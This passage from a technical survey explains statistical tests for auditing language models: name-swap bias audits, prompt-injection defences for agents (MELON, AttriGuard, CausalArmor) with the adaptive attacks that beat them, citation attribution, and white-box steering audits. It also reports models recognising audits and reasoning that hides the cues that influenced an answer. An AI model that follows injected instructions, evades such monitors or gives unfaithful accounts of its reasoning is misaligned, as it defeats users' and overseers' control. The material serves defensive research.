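In simulations with 50 records and 20 numbers in Z, Berrett and colleagues gave both tests a wrong formula for the average of A. The permutation test often had far fewer false alarms, and in a separate simulation with the correct distribution it had only slightly less power. They also tested whether the duration of a bike ride (A) was independent of whether the rider was a member or a casual user (Y), given the route and time of day (Z). They estimated the distribution of durations from 149,912 rides and tested 7,346 others. Both tests gave a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 copies. Nobody had assigned the durations at random, so this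 result depends on the accuracy of the estimated distribution. An auditor who assigns A with a random number generator doesn't need to estimate its distribution and has no excess false alarms.

### Comparing distributions of text

For a single prompt, the auditor can run the model k times with the original input and k times with an altered one. The permutation test then applies to the 2k outputs, with "original" and "altered" as the labels. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this approach for text:

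1. Compute an embedding of each of the 2k outputs.
2. List the similarities between all pairs of original outputs, then the similarities between each original output and each altered one.
3. Measure how much the two lists differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
4. Shuffle the labels of the outputs many times, recompute both lists each time, and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

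Auditors should shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities, because each output contributes to many similarities and so the similarities aren't independent. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With five runs of each kind, it can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004. An auditor who divides a 5% significance level among 1,000 prompts would need at least nine runs of each kind.

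In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in a role. They expected medical roles such as doctor and nurse to leave the answers unchanged, and roles such as comedian and child to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 0 of 8 tests of medical roles and 5 of 8 tests of other roles were significant. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests of medical roles and 6 of 28 tests of other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust.

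The results for medical roles depended heavily on the embedding. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role tests with three other embedding models, every medical role produced a significant change. As they expected, the effect was still smaller for "doctor" (a divergence of 0.03 to 0.07) than for "child" (0.35 to 0.48). The instruction to act as a doctor probably did change the answers a little, and the first embedding was not sensitive enough to detect it. Long prompts also made changes harder to detect. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect.

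### Swapped names in job, loan and medical prompts

Audits of protected attributes usually run each of many prompts once or a few times, then pool the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked 13 models whether to call back applicants whose names were the only sign of their gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called men back more often than women, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the newer models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The other two models had no significant gap.

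Keita and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction in salary estimates. Each of their five models, in each of two recruiter roles, gave the male version of a résumé a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, called women back 1.85 percentage points more often than men, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated that men would earn $899 more. The two audits used different outputs and different cues, so both results can be right. To find out whether a hiring system treats men and women equally, an auditor has to test every output the employer relies on.

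In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients, changing only the name to signal race and gender. They compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions on average, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect. An auditor therefore has to randomise the order of candidates as well as their names.

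Medical audits have produced similar results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same pain cases under eight combinations of race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The average pain ratings for different patients were within one point of each other on a scale of 0 to 10, but the evidence on opioids was weaker. In an earlier study of four models, which the same paper reports, differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions remained possible. (A later section covers how to bound a dependence when a test finds no change.)

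### Effects that cancel, and ordinary variation

The average gap between men and women can be zero even if the name affects many decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions for the man and the woman in 3,422 of 48,048 pairs, or 7.1%. It called back only the man in 1,738 of these pairs and only the woman in 1,684, so the overall callback rates differed by just 0.11 percentage points. The study used McNemar's test, which checks whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. In the XOR example, if h is 0 for half of the prompts and 1 for the rest, that test would detect no difference even though changing A reverses every answer.

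*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language varied, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, these summaries made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit of average gaps between groups could miss this instability.

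The 7.1% might also be ordinary variation between runs, since outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Young and Matthews cite measurements of clinical agents built on six models, which changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of re-runs with an unchanged prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats outputs at temperature zero as deterministic, and under that assumption the names must have caused every disagreement.

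To separate the effect of the name from random variation between runs, an auditor can run each prompt twice with the same name and once with the other name. If the name has no effect, decisions should differ as often between the two same-name runs as between runs with different names. Suppose 7.1% of decisions changed with the other name. If only 1% changed with the same name, the model would depend on the name, but if 7% did, there would be little evidence that it does.

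### Whether a new name changes only gender

Even a clear effect of the name may not be an effect of gender. Replacing "Emily" with "Ryan" changes the gender that the name suggests, but Keita and colleagues point out that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. The randomisation test is exact for the hypothesis that the output does not depend on the text the auditor changed, but attributing the effect to gender requires a further assumption about what that text conveys.

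One check is to replace a woman's name with another woman's name. If this changes decisions as often as replacing it with a man's name does, the model may be responding to individual names rather than to gender. Vohra and Ravikiran included a control of this kind, in which all the candidates in a ranking had names associated with the same race and gender.

Using many names also helps, because with only one name for each gender, no number of résumés can separate the effect of gender from the effect of those two names. Suppose a model's average salary estimate varies between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of $500, and an audit uses five names for each gender. The measured gap between men and women then has a standard error of at least $316 (500 × √(2/5)), even with a million résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran used five pairs of names for each combination of race and gender, while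 Keita and colleagues used at least 670 distinct full names for each.

Keita and colleagues had changed descriptive words along with the name, so they ran another experiment on 300 résumés to separate the two effects. They combined a male or female header (name, honorific and pronouns) with words coded as male or female. With the words held fixed, the male header raised salary estimates in three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four in the role of a senior expert. The male-coded words raised estimates in all four models in both roles. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap. An auditor who changed the header and words together would have attributed the whole gap to "gender", although much of it came from describing the applicant as decisive instead of empathetic.

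A cue may also fail to convey the attribute. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from the full profile, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They did so 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White versions, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. If a model does not identify the group from a cue, its output may stay the same even though it would treat that group differently if it did.

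### Unnatural prompts and remaining traces

Swapping a name can produce a document that rarely occurs in practice, such as a résumé with a man's name that mentions a women's rugby team. The test remains valid for the edited documents, but the model may respond differently to realistic ones. An auditor can assign the strangest combinations less often, as in the nursing and engineering example. The test then uses those assignment probabilities, but it has less power because A varies less for a given Z.

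The model may also recognise the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the audit by varying the applicants' qualifications too, the models mentioned fairness testing 2% of the time. When only the names differed, the models ranked all four candidates equally in every case. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

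An audit that varies qualifications must track how names were assigned. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional experiments, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White ones, but the Black names had happened to appear on weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Changing the name also leaves other signs of gender on the résumé, such as hobbies and word choice. Rewriting the whole résumé to remove them would change the applicant's stated experience and interests, and the auditor would have to decide which of those changes count as part of gender.

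### From re-runs back to the logs

Re-running a model tests functional dependence, but a legal dispute may be about what caused a past decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If such a system has changed since it rejected an applicant, swapping names in the current version may give a different result from swapping them in the version that made the decision.

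An employer could collect better evidence for future disputes by randomising inputs during normal operation. For example, it could hide the name from the model in a random half of real applications and record which ones. Because the employer would know the probability of hiding a name, it could run an exact randomisation test of whether names affected the ratings that the version in use gave to real applications. To test for a difference by gender, it could compare the effect of showing the name for women with the effect for men. The logs would support such tests only for inputs that the employer had thought to randomise.

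## Hidden instructions and retrieved documents

Nobody can plan to randomise an instruction that an attacker has yet to write, as an employer can with applicants' names. A defence against hidden instructions has to judge each action as the agent proposes it, usually with a single re-run. This is too little data for a statistical test, because a permutation test on one original run and one re-run cannot produce a p-value below 1/2. These defences instead compare the two runs by a fixed rule, and researchers measure how often the rule fails on benchmark tasks.

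### Re-running an agent without the user's request

If a hidden instruction has taken over an agent, the agent's next action should no longer depend on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, state this as conditional independence. Let A be the user's request together with the agent's earlier steps, Y the next action, and Z the text the agent has retrieved. During a successful attack,

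p(y | a, z) ≈ p(y | z).

Their defence, also called MELON, checks for this at every step:

1. Replace the user's request with a neutral prompt, which asks the model to summarise the retrieved text and carry out any instructions in it. Remove the agent's earlier steps.
2. Record the tool calls that this masked run makes. (A tool call is a request to another program, for example to send an email or transfer money.)
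3. Compute an embedding of each tool call in the original run, and compare it with the embeddings of all the calls recorded so far.
4. Stop the agent if any similarity exceeds 0.8.

MELON keeps the earlier recorded calls because the masked run starts on the attacker's task immediately, while the original run may finish the user's task first. It doesn't flag every tool call in the masked run, because many hidden instructions fail to influence the original run.

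Unlike the tests in earlier sections, MELON raises an alarm when the output seems independent of A. Matching outputs are usually weak evidence of independence, but they can be strong evidence here. An agent with a neutral prompt would almost never transfer money to a particular account unless the retrieved text contained an instruction to do so.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office agents, using 629 attack cases and four styles of attack. For agents built on GPT-4o, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. MELON's comparison can't distinguish these tasks from attacks because in both, the agent's actions come from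 the retrieved text. Zhu and colleagues consider the alarms justified because the user had allowed unchecked instructions to run.

Of 66 examined attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls. In another 10, the original run reused information it had already retrieved while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining 8, the agent made up information or called a tool that did not exist.

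A bound in the same paper shows that errors become rare if MELON averages the similarity over many neutral prompts. With n prompts, a threshold θ and an expected similarity μ during an attack, the probability of missing the attack is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). For n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.7, this bound is about 0.03%. It holds only if μ is above θ. An attack that works through text alone produces no matching tool calls, so extra prompts do not help.

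A hidden instruction can also alter an action the user requested, such as by changing the account number in a payment. The action then depends on both the request and the page. The masked run has no payment to make, so it may not produce a matching call.

Later tests of MELON were much less favourable. He, Zhu and colleagues (*AttriGuard*, 2026) gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded against an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 of 61 cases where all the fixed attacks had failed. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (*MetaPI*, 2026) adapted attacks to three more realistic benchmarks. Between 26% and 35% of these attacks succeeded against MELON, compared with 44% to 50% against undefended agents. MELON also made the agents worse at harmless tasks.

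### Re-running it with weaker instructions

AttriGuard, the defence that He, Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the user's request and changes the retrieved text. Deleting that text would remove facts the agent needs, so a language model rewrites it to keep the facts and weaken the commands. It turns structured data into plain prose and direct address into reported speech. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ..." A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

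Let c be a proposed tool call. The quantity of interest is the retrieved text's control effect on c:

log p(c | original text) − log p(c | rewritten text),

where both probabilities also depend on the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard re-runs the agent once on the rewritten text, with the earlier actions held fixed, and checks whether the call appears again. An exact repeat goes ahead. If the re-run calls the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. AttriGuard blocks any other call.

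Random variation between runs can hide an attack from MELON, which detects attacks by looking for a match. AttriGuard looks for a difference instead, so the same variation can cause it to block a harmless action. He, Zhu and colleagues saw this happen with AttriGuard on travel tasks that took up to 18 tool calls. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by about 20% with a Llama model whose calls varied between runs.

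AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in its main comparison on AgentDojo, and its adaptive attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. However, the evaluation excluded attacks that work only through text and tasks in which the user hands a decision over to untrusted content. The same kinds of case account for most of MELON's missed attacks and all of its false alarms.

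### Scoring the request against the retrieved text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare how strongly each part of the context supports an action. When an agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, their method computes a leave-one-out score for each part X:

Δ(X) = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | context without X).

The method divides each score by the number of tokens in the action and flags a retrieved text if its score is higher than that of the user's request. Suppose an agent proposes a payment to an attacker, and the payment has a probability of 0.9 with the full context, 0.85 without the user's request and 0.001 without a certain web page. Before division, the scores are 0.06 for the request and 6.8 for the page, so the method flags the page.

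A language model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and the agent chooses its action again. The defence also hides reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's instruction. Across all the models and attacks tested, 0.29% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.75% when the reasoning stayed visible.

The method computes its scores with a smaller model in place of the agent's own. This makes it fast, but the scores measure the smaller model's dependence rather than the agent's. An attacker could also spread an instruction over several texts so that removing any one of them has little effect. Kim, Parmar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do in natural language and suggest testing groups of texts together.

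### When the action should depend on the retrieved text

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The probability of the correct payment is 0.9 with the full context, 0.01 without the request, and one in a million without the lookup result, because the agent would have to guess the number. The leave-one-out scores are 4.5 for the request and 13.7 for the lookup, so CausalArmor would flag the lookup even though the agent did what the user wanted.

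Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 pairs of cases to measure this effect. The user authorised the same action with the same details in both cases of a pair, but one detail came from the user's request in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. They reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its published description and computed it with two models. With both models, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 pairs when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change of source moved the score further than changing the action to one the user had not authorised.

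With the threshold described above and Llama computing the scores, the reconstruction flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75% of unauthorised ones. A threshold strict enough to flag no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones. A false flag does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks actions, because the agent can choose again after the text is cleaned.

AttriGuard had a similar problem, blocking 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unauthorised calls were more likely to reappear exactly in the re-run, and AttriGuard allowed exact matches without further review. It still helped when agents ran to completion on 14 tasks with conflicting retrieved text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it.

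More accurate measurement of dependence would not solve this, because a payment to Alice and a payment to an attacker can both depend on retrieved text. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a rule about which sources may decide what. A lookup may supply Alice's account number, for instance, but may not choose who gets paid. (Some systems enforce such rules by keeping untrusted text away from decisions by design, which a later section covers.)

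Labelling the sources is not enough to make a model follow such a rule. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a statement that favoured a wrong action and labelled it either trusted or untrusted. It lowered the log-odds of the correct choice by 2.1 when the label was "trusted" and still by 1.1 when it was "untrusted". (Log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, added up here over the tokens of the choice.)

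### Removing passages at random

For a cited document, A is the passage, Z is the question and the other passages, and Y is the answer. Removing each passage in turn gives a leave-one-out score for each. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a method that removes many passages at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the passages, with every subset equally likely.
2. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to log-odds.
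3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which passages were present.
4. Use each passage's weight in the linear model as its score.

The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. Answers often rely on only a few sources, so a modest number of subsets can be enough. The method scores an answer the model has already written, which avoids the random variation of generating new answers but requires access to token probabilities.

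Newer work mostly tries to reduce the number of model runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) computes leave-one-out scores with less computation, for example by using a smaller model in place of the real one, but loses some accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one reusable model to predict the effects of removing sources, whereas ContextCite fits a new one for each answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

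### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose two retrieved passages state the same date, and the model doesn't know it from training. With one or both passages present, the log-odds of the correct answer are +3, a probability of about 95%. With neither, they are −3, or about 5%. Removing only one passage leaves the log-odds unchanged, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, although removing both passages lowers the log-odds by 6.

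*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for two copyright owners with nearly identical works and proposes Shapley values to solve it. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the log-odds when it is added to the context, taken over all the orders in which the passages could be added. In our example, whichever passage comes first raises the log-odds by 6 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 3.

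ContextCite's linear model also gives each passage a weight of 3 here, if we ignore the lasso penalty. With more copies, the methods disagree:

| Passages that state the date | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit to random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.375 |

With five copies of a passage, each copy comes first among the five in one-fifth of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 6/5. In the linear fit, a copy has an effect only if the random subset omits the other four, which happens one time in 16. Its weight is therefore 6/16, which the lasso may reduce to zero.

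The leave-one-out score of 0 is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on the first passage given the second. To find out whether the answer came from the documents at all, a monitor should let A be the set of all passages that state the date, and remove them together. Shapley values are useful for dividing credit, but they average over contexts that the model never saw, so a positive value does not show that removing the passage from the actual context would change the answer.

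Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in such documents and found copies of 59 of them elsewhere in the same document. For 41% to 56% of the facts with copies, hiding only the reference location left the answer unchanged, while hiding every copy changed it. In these cases, someone who hid only the reference location would have wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on the fact.

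Redundancy can also hide a risk in an agent. An outdated address in an agent's memory may have no effect while a trusted lookup gives the right one, but the agent may send an email to the outdated address if the lookup fails. Liao and colleagues tested for this by removing trusted evidence. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent chose correctly with the full context, incorrectly after they removed the trusted evidence, and correctly again after they also removed the unauthorised evidence.

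Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids these runs for search engines that write answers from several sources. It splits the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and credits each point to the best available source. The Shapley values are then easy to compute, but they measure how well the sources support the answer. A source can support an answer even if the model didn't use that source to write it.

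### When the model already knew the fact

A fact learned in training acts like another copy that nobody can remove. Suppose a passage states a date that the model also learned in training, and the log-odds are +3 with or without the passage. The passage then scores 0 under all three methods, even if the model copied the date from it, because removal only shows whether the model needed the passage, and the model may use a passage it didn't need.

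Abbas and colleagues' false-date test avoids this problem. They found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from training, depending on the model. In the four largest of their six models, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The result depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from training was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A less believable date apparently makes the model more likely to rely on its training. The experiment therefore measures what the model does when a passage contradicts its training, which may differ from what it did when the two agreed. Small traces of the original date also affect the result. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date in the passages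 but forgot to change it in the titles, the measured rates were roughly twice as high.

They then tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the claims that came from training. They measured accuracy as the probability that a method ranks a random claim from training as more likely to have come from training than a random claim from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Checking whether the passages support the claim did no better than guessing, and leave-one-out scores reached 0.54 to 0.67. The best method, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with all the passages and with none. But this comparison mainly shows whether the model learned the fact in training, and even if it did, its answer may still come from the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also found that existing methods were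 near chance at distinguishing the two sources.

### Citations that follow the wording

A citation can also be unfaithful because the model chose the passage for its wording. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model generates an answer first and then finds a passage to cite. They tested for it by adding words from an answer to another document and checking whether the model cited that document instead.

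Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

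The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it never cited that passage for the claim. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

The control mattered most in a version of the test that added the words to a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence. The researchers had chosen the passage because the model cited it, so the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the words added, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like overwhelming evidence of unfaithfulness if there were no control to compare it with.

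This test changes the passages and looks at the citation, while Abbas and colleagues looked at the answer. A model could take a fact from the article about Ledger and still choose its citation by matching words. The two sets of rates therefore measure different failures, and a monitor can't add them together or use one to confirm the other.

Removing documents can reveal failures that checking the citations would miss. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer about the nationalities of two film directors that cited exactly the right two documents. The researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is one example, and because the measure counts a change in citations as influence, the seven documents may not have contributed to the answer itself.

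### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor could check whether that reasoning mentions the input in question. To test whether the reasoning is a reliable guide, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a claim that an expert favours a certain option. They then look at the cases where the cue changed the answer and check whether the reasoning says so. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that the first experiments of this kind found that cues systematically influenced models that never mentioned them.

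Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones on multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, while the ordinary DeepSeek model did so 7% of the time. Both models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

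These percentages depend on knowing that the cue caused the change. Suppose 40 of 100 answers switch to the suggested option when the cue is present, but 10 would have switched in an ordinary re-run. If the model mentions the cue in 24 of the 40 cases, the apparent rate of mention is 60%. If all 24 mentions are among the 30 switches the cue caused, the true rate is 80%. As in the audits of names, researchers can correct for this with a baseline of ordinary re-runs.

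If a model mentions a hidden cue in 59% of the answers the cue influenced, reasoning that doesn't mention a cue is still weak evidence that none had an effect. Suppose a cue influences 10% of answers, and the model never mentions a cue that had no effect. When an answer's reasoning mentions no cue, the probability that one influenced it falls from 10% to 4.4%. For a model that mentions the cue in only 7% of the answers it influenced, the probability falls to 9.4%.

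An attacker can make an agent's explanations even less reliable. He, Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's control may produce a plausible justification for a harmful action, so their defence ignores the agent's explanations.

When the account does mention an input, a monitor can check it by removing that input and running the model again. Models sometimes provide useful information without being asked. Abbas and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the test records for the largest Qwen model, the output included the false date from the passage, the date learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never produced such output.

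## What access to weights and activations adds

A monitor with white-box access can inspect the computation that produced an answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have this access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than submit inputs and read outputs. They pointed out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure, but understanding the computation could also provide evidence that a failure doesn't occur.

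Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to compare its answers to conservative and liberal users case by case. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to recognise the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers.

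### Computing probabilities instead of sampling

Most simply, a monitor with the weights can compute some probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs. Five re-runs will usually miss a hidden instruction that succeeds one time in twenty. But if the agent's choice is a single token, the monitor can compute that token's probability with the instruction (5%) and without it (0%), using one pass through the model for each. This involves no sampling, so the theorems about statistical tests do not apply. For longer outputs, the monitor can compute the probability of any particular text, but there are too many possible texts to check them all.

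The two computed distributions will almost never be exactly equal. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely leave a language model in different internal states. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so randomly drawn initial weights give distinct states with probability one. They also show that training by gradient descent preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

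*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to output distributions. Under this extension, changing any token of the prompt, even a comma, almost surely changes the next-token probabilities at least slightly. The proofs treat weights as real numbers, so they don't rule out rounding that could make two distributions equal. Exact functional independence is therefore too strict a test for a language model. A monitor has to test whether the change exceeds a stated size or alters a decision, such as which token is most likely.

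### Conditioning on a layer

A monitor could also add activations to the logs and run a conditional independence test on them. Let H be the complete state of one layer, meaning its activations at every token position, and let Y be the next token. The later layers compute Y from H alone, so

p(y | a, z, h) = p(y | h).

Y is therefore independent of A given H in every model, even one that bases its whole decision on A. A valid test would rarely reject this hypothesis, and the monitor would learn nothing about the model from the result. H is an intermediate step between A and Y, like the agent's written plan in an earlier example, so conditioning on it hides A's effect on Y.

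The monitor could instead condition on part of the state, such as 100 units that seem to represent the user's request, and test whether A affects the output by any other route. The hypothesis that it doesn't can be false, so the test could be informative. But the 100 activations are nearly continuous and their combined values hardly ever repeat, so the monitor again needs accurate regressions in many dimensions. Conditioning on more units doesn't help, because they may identify the prompt, and then A never varies once their values are known.

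### Probes, gradients and changed activations

Three other white-box methods provide evidence, but none alone shows whether the output depends on A. A probe is a classifier that predicts A from activations, and if it succeeds, the activations contain information about A. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes with a very small change in A at one input. Overwriting some activations during a run shows whether those activations affect the output.

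Suppose A and Z are numbers between 0 and 1, and a network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(A + Z), h₂ = ReLU(A), Y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neither sum is ever negative here, so Y = A + Z − A = Z. A probe can read A perfectly from h₂, yet changing A does not change the output.

Overwriting activations can also mislead. With A = 1 and Z = 1, the hidden units are (2, 1) and the output is 1. If the monitor sets only h₂ to 0, the output becomes 2, so h₂ affects the output even though A does not. The state (2, 0) cannot occur naturally, because h₁ = 2 requires A = 1. If the monitor instead copies both units from a run with A = 0, the state is (1, 0) and the output stays at 1. This correctly shows that A has no effect, but replacing the whole layer gives the same result as re-running the model with A changed.

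A gradient can be zero even when the output depends on the input. In a network with one unit, Y = ReLU(A + Z − 1), the unit is off at A = 0.2 and Z = 0.3, so the gradient with respect to A is zero. Raising A to 0.9 turns the unit on and gives an output of 0.2. Language models add another difficulty because their inputs are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in a token's embedding, and there may be no other token in that direction.

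A successful probe is especially weak evidence for language models, because their activations almost surely identify the entire prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt from one layer's states by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. This also weakens Casper and colleagues' example, because a classifier that cannot find the user's politics in the activations has failed to extract information that is almost certainly there. The failure is still some evidence if the classifier extracts this information at least as well as the model's later layers do, but the auditor would have to show that.

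### An audit by steering

Steering changes activations along a direction that represents a concept. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used it to audit language models for gender and racial bias:

1. Record the model's activations on texts with masculine, feminine and neutral language, and compute a direction that separates masculine from feminine. For race, use texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English.
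2. Remove explicit statements of gender or race from the test prompts, or mark them as unknown.
3. At one layer, remove each activation vector's existing component along the direction, then add λ times the steering vector. Repeat for values of λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the output from λ, and use its slope as the sensitivity score.

The simulated decisions were court verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. For credit scoring, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters estimated the probability that each of 1,000 loan applicants was a bad risk. In the table, negative scores mean lower estimates for women. Input-test scores are differences in percentage points, and steering scores are changes per unit of λ.

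| Model | Gender stated | Gender implied by name | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The second direction came from a different set of texts. For a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the first direction gave a score of −1.17. That is smaller in magnitude than the score for stated gender, which the paper lists as −1.30 in one place and −1.78 in another.

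With Llama, stating the applicant's gender made little difference, but steering revealed a substantial dependence on gender. Cyberey and colleagues then confirmed this dependence with an input test that used first names. The score was −4.26 for names that almost always belong to one sex, and it shrank to −1.26 when they included slightly less distinctive names. Steering therefore revealed a real dependence that the first input test had missed, though a better input test could have found it without white-box access. The steering and input-test effects are not directly comparable in size, because λ covers a range of two units. If the response is linear, steering Llama from one end of that range to the other changes its estimate by about 10 points.

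The verdicts are harder to interpret. The models received only a transcript of something the defendant had said and output a decision on whether to convict. Positive scores mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Race implied by dialect | Race stated | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
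| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

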